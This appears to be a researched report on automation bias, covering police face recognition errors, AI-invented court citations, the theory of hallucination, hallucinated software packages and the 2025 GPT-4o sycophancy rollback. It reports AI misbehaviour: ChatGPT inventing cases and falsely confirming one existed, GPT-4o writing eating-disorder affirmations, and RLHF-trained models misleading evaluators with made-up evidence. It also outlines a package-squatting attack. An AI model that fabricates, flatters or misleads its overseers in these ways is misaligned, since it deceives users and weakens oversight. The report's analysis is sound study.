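In the second case, the witness's certainty barely changes the chance of guilt. An officer who sees a strong likeness between the photographs also adds little, because the search was designed to find people who look alike. Fingerprints, phone locations and payment records are much better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

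According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from a set of photographs in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests then known to have followed a face recognition search. In some of the others, an officer or another person confirmed the match by eye.

### How a verdict shifts people's judgement of faces

People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces even without a computer's suggestion. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how a suggestion changes their answers. The researchers showed 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or from another human. Whether or not the faces in a pair matched, half of the labelled volunteers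 saw the pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people". The analysis left out 33 volunteers who had made mistakes on pairs of celebrities.

| Label | Wrongly called different people the same | Correctly called the same person the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels did not measurably reduce the volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. They changed the volunteers' criterion, the amount of likeness they required before calling two faces the same, and a "same" label lowered it. Telling officers to look more carefully may therefore do little good, because the volunteers were still comparing the faces when the labels influenced them.

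Labels from humans had almost the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. A colleague's confident tip might therefore sway a detective as much as a computer match would, but a colleague can't search 38.5 million photographs for a lookalike.

The effect was modest. Volunteers still rejected 75% of the false pairs labeled "same". They were not trained examiners, nobody's liberty depended on their answers, and they had no time limit. They also judged single pairs, whereas a police search returns the closest faces from a whole gallery, so real cases can be harder. A follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), found that volunteers relied more on the algorithm's decision when the faces were masked.

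A system's suggestions can also help people match faces. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes earlier experiments in which labels based on a real system's scores made people more accurate than they were without help. As with the radiologists, whether the suggestions do more good than harm depends on how often the system is right on the cases in question.

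### Written policies and what officers did

Most departments whose practices are known tell officers that a search result is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's written order calls results "strictly investigative leads". St. Louis's policy warns that they are "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for a decision. Officers who treat a lead as proof are misusing the tool in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because they rely on it for more than it can do.

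The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition and obtained records of resulting arrests from 40. Only 23 departments' records had enough detail to show whether officers had sought other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The 15 include any department with at least one such arrest, so the figure doesn't show what share of arrests lacked such evidence. Not everyone arrested this way was innocent. One of the four people arrested without corroboration in Florence, Kentucky, pleaded guilty.

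Officers sometimes accepted very little corroboration, as in the case of Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis. Detectives ran a face recognition search on a blurred image of an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask. The victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little, first pointed to another man in the line-up. After a detective encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge ruled the identification inadmissible, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024.

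In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. The search had returned hundreds of photographs, and a trained examiner for the state of Michigan had picked out Williams's, citing features such as his lips and facial hair growth. A line-up followed, and police held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant for someone the software identified. Detroit now forbids an arrest based only on a search result and a photo line-up, as does Indiana. Such a rule closes a gap in policies like Jacksonville Beach's, which told officers to make their own identification but did not say what would count as corroboration,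 so an officer there could have believed that a line-up was enough.

Courts may impose a similar requirement. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective in Florence over his 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith as writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The search had linked the suspect to two different men, Osorio and somebody with a Facebook profile, according to the newsletter Uniting Now's *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man* (2026), so at least one of the results had to be wrong.

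The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing. For now, Meredith has refused him qualified immunity, which protects US officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. The ruling settles none of the disputed facts, but it suggests that officers take a legal risk if they hide how they found a suspect, since Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained his warrant if he had given a full account.

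Secrecy can also damage a case against someone who may be guilty. In Cleveland, police searched the home of a man named Tolbert and found evidence that led to a murder charge. They had not told the judge who issued the warrant that they were relying on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*. The trial judge suppressed the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

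### How often a search finds the right person

Police value face recognition because it can give them a name when other methods have failed. They credit it with helping to solve many difficult cases, including those arising from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Investigators of the attack also gathered phone locations and social media posts, so the convictions support using the software for leads but are little evidence of its reliability on its own. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor in Florence, defends greater discretion for officers, saying they must be free "to use common sense".

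The trade publication Biometric Update argues that police practice is at fault and that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who resemble a suspect (*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*). Simple checks would probably have cleared most of the people in these cases, which supports its view of the police. But finding a close resemblance is a success only if the offender is among the photos being searched. If not, better software will return an innocent person who looks more like the offender, which makes the false match more convincing.

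Nobody knows how often police face recognition searches identify the right person. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that no independent test has measured its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Nor can an error rate be calculated from the 15 known wrongful arrests, because few departments keep records of their searches. When the Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure of the searches. Wrongly accused people may never learn that a search led police to them, and court files may not mention searches that produced useful leads.

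## Invented court citations and invented software packages

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had paused the limit, and they cited court decisions in support. At least six of those decisions had been invented by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

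### What the lawyers checked

The judge, P. Kevin Castel, reconstructed the events in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, then to "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT gave him summaries and excerpts, but never a full decision.

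Schwartz found two of the cases on his firm's research service but searched for another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up". Castel could not tell whether this search came before the March filing or only before a second submission in April. Either way, Schwartz had direct evidence against the machine's output and explained it away, which is an example of automation bias.

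Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. He read it for style and grammar but did not open any of the cases. This second human check failed because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years.

*Varghese* looked genuine at a glance. It named real federal judges and had a docket number and a citation, although both belonged to other cases. But anyone who read the first few paragraphs could have seen that something was wrong. The case began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's claim that an airline had refused to let him board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

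Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered LoDuca to supply copies, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. LoDuca and his colleague did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named on the fake decisions. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had told the truth in March or April.

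Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. In his first affidavit, he implied that this answer had misled him. Twelve days later he swore that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. The episode is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's reassurance leads lawyers to submit fake cases.

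The chatbot's assurance that the case existed added almost no evidence, because the same parameters that made the invented case likely text also made "yes, it exists" likely text. Police had the same problem when facial recognition software selected a man for his resemblance to the offender and a witness then picked him out. Searching a legal database is a far better check because its contents don't depend on the chatbot.

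### The count of cases since 2023

The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin began collecting court decisions about filings containing AI-invented material in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is mostly limited to cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to the ABA Journal's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

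The total is still rising, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by 23 November, on pace for about 200. These counts may grow as he finds more decisions. Courts rule some time after a filing, so the decline partly reflects what people filed months earlier.

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and a retest of older findings supports him. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that a Stanford researcher and a colleague tested 20 models released between 2024 and 2026 with the prompts from studies of 50 known quirks. The newest models hardly ever invented references. People who use older models will still get more invented references.

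"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. A few thousand is tiny compared with the number of documents courts receive. But the University of North Carolina's law library, in *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), points out that the count includes only cases where someone was caught and the court wrote about it.

Opposing lawyers gain by exposing a false citation in a court filing, as Avianca's did. Nobody has as strong a reason to look for one in a scientific paper, and many seem to get through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinations. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

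The law library counted 1,058 US cases by June 2026, and about 60% of them involved people who represented themselves. Where lawyers were responsible, they tended to work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 such cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so that figure doesn't by itself show that their lawyers are more careless. They may have less money for databases and fewer colleagues to check their work. Schwartz's firm subscribed to neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis.

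Specialist legal tools reduce the risk but do not remove it. They retrieve real documents and have a language model write an answer from them, but the model can still describe a real case wrongly. The law library cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers.

Errors of that kind may now be replacing invented cases, as a Texas Lawyer headline that Robert links to suggests, though the evidence so far is mostly individual examples. Brinsa's blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases, which were real. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

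Misdescribed cases are not new, however. Charlotin's entry for Mata's lawsuit lists seven, alongside ten fabrications. They may simply be more noticeable now that there are fewer fabrications. They take longer to catch than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument.

### Why training produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; three of the four contributors worked at OpenAI) explains hallucination by comparing the task of generating a statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Generating is at least as hard in a precise sense, because a model that generates only valid statements must in effect separate them from invalid ones.

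The proof imagines a pile of statements. Half are valid ones from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can use it to sort the pile by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods and prove that

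**share of outputs that are false ≥ 2 × share of the pile misjudged − (number of valid statements / number of falsehoods) − calibration gap**

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. The gap is usually small after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

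Both ways of misjudging a statement lead to false outputs. If the model puts a falsehood above the threshold, it will sometimes generate that falsehood. If it puts a valid statement below the threshold, it gives that statement too little probability. When the calibration gap is small, the missing probability has to go to other statements below the threshold, and most of it goes to falsehoods because they usually far outnumber valid statements there. The factor of two appears because valid statements and falsehoods each make up half of the pile.

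Birthdays are a simple example. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can only guess among 365 dates, so nearly every date it generates for that person will be false. Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words.

Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many such gaps there are. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone new at about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to this text should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The citation of an obscure court decision is a similar fact, because the parties' names don't reveal its volume and page number.

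This result applies to facts with no pattern and to models that have completed only the first stage of training. It does not mean that every language model must hallucinate, because a program that answered from a fixed list of facts, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never do so.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to answer "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so, because most of the tests on which they compete give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests Kalai's group examined were scored this way.

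Under such scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three of them right and scores 73, so it ranks higher despite giving 27 false answers.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

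**p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)**

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A model therefore gains by answering when its confidence exceeds the target and loses when its confidence is lower.

| Confidence target (t) | Penalty for an error | Average score, 10% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
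| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

With a target of 0.5, the cautious model in the example would still score 70, while the one that guesses would score 73 − 27 = 46.

Scoring can discourage guessing only if a model has some information about when it is likely to be wrong. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found such information in ten fairly small open models. The researchers gave them unanswerable questions, such as ones about a passage that did not contain the answer. Signals inside the models separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that promoted abstaining often acted too late and too weakly to outweigh the parts that promoted answering, which acted early.

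Rewarding models for abstaining reduces errors, but it can also eliminate many right answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained small models on medical exam questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable reward for "I don't know". With that reward at 0.3, one model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and its right answers from 67.5% to 48.0%. It lost almost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. A smaller model with the same reward abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

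The theory may also place too much blame on public tests. Companies choose their own training rewards, so they could penalise false answers even if those tests do not. But a company that did so might rank lower than its rivals, and users may prefer a chatbot that always has an answer.

### When people stop answering "I don't know"

People can abstain too, but they are much less likely to when an AI gives them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to a language model's answers.

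The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually get wrong. Few people write about such details online, so the model had little text to learn them from. Participants could query the model live in the first experiment, and in the others they saw wrong answers it had generated earlier. The answers appeared automatically in the fifth experiment (Study 4), while in the rest participants had to ask for them.

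In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining. The table shows the share of questions on which people abstained.

| Study | Participants | Unpaid: without AI | Unpaid: with AI | Paid: without AI | Paid: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | | |
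| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Unpaid participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI therefore displaced right answers that people would have given by themselves, as well as filling gaps with wrong guesses. In Study 2, unpaid participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

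The payment rule was the same as a confidence target of 0.5, so answering paid only if a participant was more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI answered more than 90% of questions but were right on just 14% to 17%, so on average they lost money by answering. Their mistake was overconfidence, since their average confidence in Study 2 was 73.5 and answering was sensible for anyone that confident.

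Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's answer on 4.53 questions out of six, down from 5.27, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. The researchers predicted that payment would increase abstention less when AI was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. The sums were tiny, so larger ones might have had more effect.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. That does not quite follow, since the participants could not have known how the researchers chose the questions. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has reason to trust its answer about a uniform. The experiments show how people behave when a system fails without warning, but they can't show whether AI advice does more harm than good in ordinary use.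 If the AI had usually been right, fewer "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement.

### Invented software packages

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They install packages, or collections of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python, usually with one short command that includes the package's name. Almost anyone can add a package to these registries under a name that isn't taken.

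Language models sometimes write code that uses packages that do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About 5% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. The models tested are now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer names, especially if they can look a name up.

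An invented name normally does little harm, because the installation fails with an error message. An attacker can change that in three steps:

1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes the invented names that keep coming up.
2. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads a package containing malicious code.
3. A programmer gets the same name from a model and installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.

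The attack depends on models repeating their mistakes. When Spracklen and colleagues ran a sample of prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. The attacker does not need access to the model or the programmer's computer, but the attack works only if the programmer, or a program acting for them, installs the package without finding out who made it.

Once someone has registered an invented package name, a programmer who looks it up will find a real package, perhaps with a convincing description. Something similar happened to *Varghese* by accident. Castel attached the fake decision to his opinion as a warning, and Westlaw and LexisNexis both initially copied its full text into their databases, including links from its citations, according to the law library. They removed the text within days. A programmer therefore needs to check a package's age, maintainers and code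 as well as its existence.

### Code that looks fine

A programmer can look up a package name to see whether it exists. A lookup won't reveal many other errors in AI-written code, because the program runs and gives the right result on ordinary inputs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find these errors. They gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but had a hidden defect in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

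Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. The researchers traced how far people got in each task.

| Stage | Tasks (out of 71) |
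|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in different ways. The biggest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran the task's example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have done so immediately, because the balance should have been zero.

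In another five tasks, people ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant. Schwartz similarly searched for *Varghese*, found nothing and cited it anyway.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests and understood the results better. Some of the gain may be due to practice, or to suspicion that the tasks contained traps.

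These rates depend heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after one that had failed the automatic check, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the difference may not appear in a larger study.

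## A chatbot update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote. In one test, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

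OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. OpenAI has an interest in how people see the episode and did not publish its training data, but in both accounts it admits mistakes that outsiders could not have discovered.

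### What changed, and what the tests showed

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o wrote answers to prompts, and OpenAI scored each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it was correct, safe and helpful. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

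The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to favor flattery.

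OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but the ones it required before a launch did not measure sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that its answers had improved. Asking ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real had the same flaw, because the check was not independent of what it was checking.

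Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but managers trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

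### How a slight preference becomes a habit

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training. Developers therefore often collect a limited number of comparisons between two answers and fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r* that predicts people's choices:

**P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))**

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%.

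Suppose that people's choices fit the rule *r* = quality, plus 0.5 if the answer agrees with the user. An agreeable answer that is 0.3 worse in quality still scores 0.2 higher, so it wins σ(0.2), or 55%, of comparisons. Raters are close to indifferent, but training a model only to maximise *r* favours giving the agreeable answer every time, rather than 55% of the time, because that answer always scores higher.

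| How much worse the agreeable answer is | Comparisons it wins | What a model that maximises r does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | Always agrees |
| 0.3 | 55% | Always agrees |
| 0.5 | 50% | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 0.7 | 45% | Never agrees |

Developers usually restrain this process by penalising the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is to give the agreeable answer with probability σ(0.2 / β). With β = 1, the model gives the agreeable answer 55% of the time, which is how often the raters preferred it. With the same rater preferences, weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 raises this to 88%, and β = 0.05 raises it to 98%.

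### How strongly people's ratings favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure which features of an answer predict people's choices. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had used in training, and had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped an answer to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. In the formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a bonus of about 0.24, so the 0.5 in the example is roughly double what this data set would support.

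During training on such preferences, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on work that users said they liked, but not every form of sycophancy increased. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in the model before this training began.

Some of the agreement that people reward is deserved, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid. Across three collections of human preferences, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between two answers, the margin was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about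 moral or personal matters. In a collection designed to represent people from five countries, the margin for such claims was slightly negative. How much people reward flattery therefore depends on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models after every stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before preference training, each model already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

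These results do not refute OpenAI's account of its update. The models that Yang and colleagues studied were small, and their developers had used fixed collections of preferences, not ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI also writes that some of its example answers come from existing models. If older preferences had made those models sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating them. Still, the results suggest that removing ratings from training would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

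### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Training on human approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), might also make wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

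Training the model raised the share of its answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The trained model had begun to support wrong answers with evidence that was selectively chosen from the story or made up.

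*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code in ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. It reports that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When the reviewers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

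The reviewers corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where the software cut off about a third of the prompts. What remains of the original result is still relevant to supervision, because training on approval will reward persuasion if neither the model nor its judge can tell what is true. But the experiment is poor evidence that this happens when both have the information they need.

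### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts, where users can't look up the right answer. They first gave 11 models thousands of descriptions of people's behaviour, and the models endorsed the behaviour 49% more often than human advisers. Of these descriptions, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases. In one example described by The Decoder, somebody had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

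The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read either an approving or a disapproving reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves on seven-point scales after approving replies than after disapproving ones.

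| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with friendly or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Three-quarters of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approval. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it. A company that judges its chatbot by ratings and repeat visits will see approving replies as an improvement.

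The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than flattery making them surer. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who became more confident was not necessarily mistaken. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation and did not follow up to see whether anyone apologised.

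Flattery may matter less when people discuss public issues. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from strictly objective to extremely agreeable. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

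### Why people like it

People respond to a flattering program much as they do to a flattering person. In experiments by Reeves and Nass summarised in *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, participants who were flattered by a computer liked it more than did those who received criticism or no feedback. *Why we believe chatbots* attributes such results to people's habit of applying social rules to anything that behaves somewhat like a person. Users take politeness and quick, coherent replies as signs of competence, although a chatbot can give a polite answer that is wrong.

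Knowing that a machine wrote the advice does not seem to protect people. When Cheng and colleagues credited replies to either an AI or a person in an experiment, participants trusted the "AI" replies less, but approval from an "AI" affected their judgement just as much as approval from a "person". Friendly wording made no measurable difference to their judgement either. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected. Many people assume that a computer, unlike a friend, does not take sides, which makes its approval harder to discount.

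Isolated people who talk mainly to a chatbot are probably more exposed because they have fewer chances to hear a second opinion, but none of these experiments tested this directly. The evidence about distressed users is better. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give friendlier answers. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user's message also expressed sadness, the gap between the friendly models and the originals widened to 11.9 points. Training the models to be cold did not cause a similar loss of accuracy, so friendliness was the likely cause.

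### Current models

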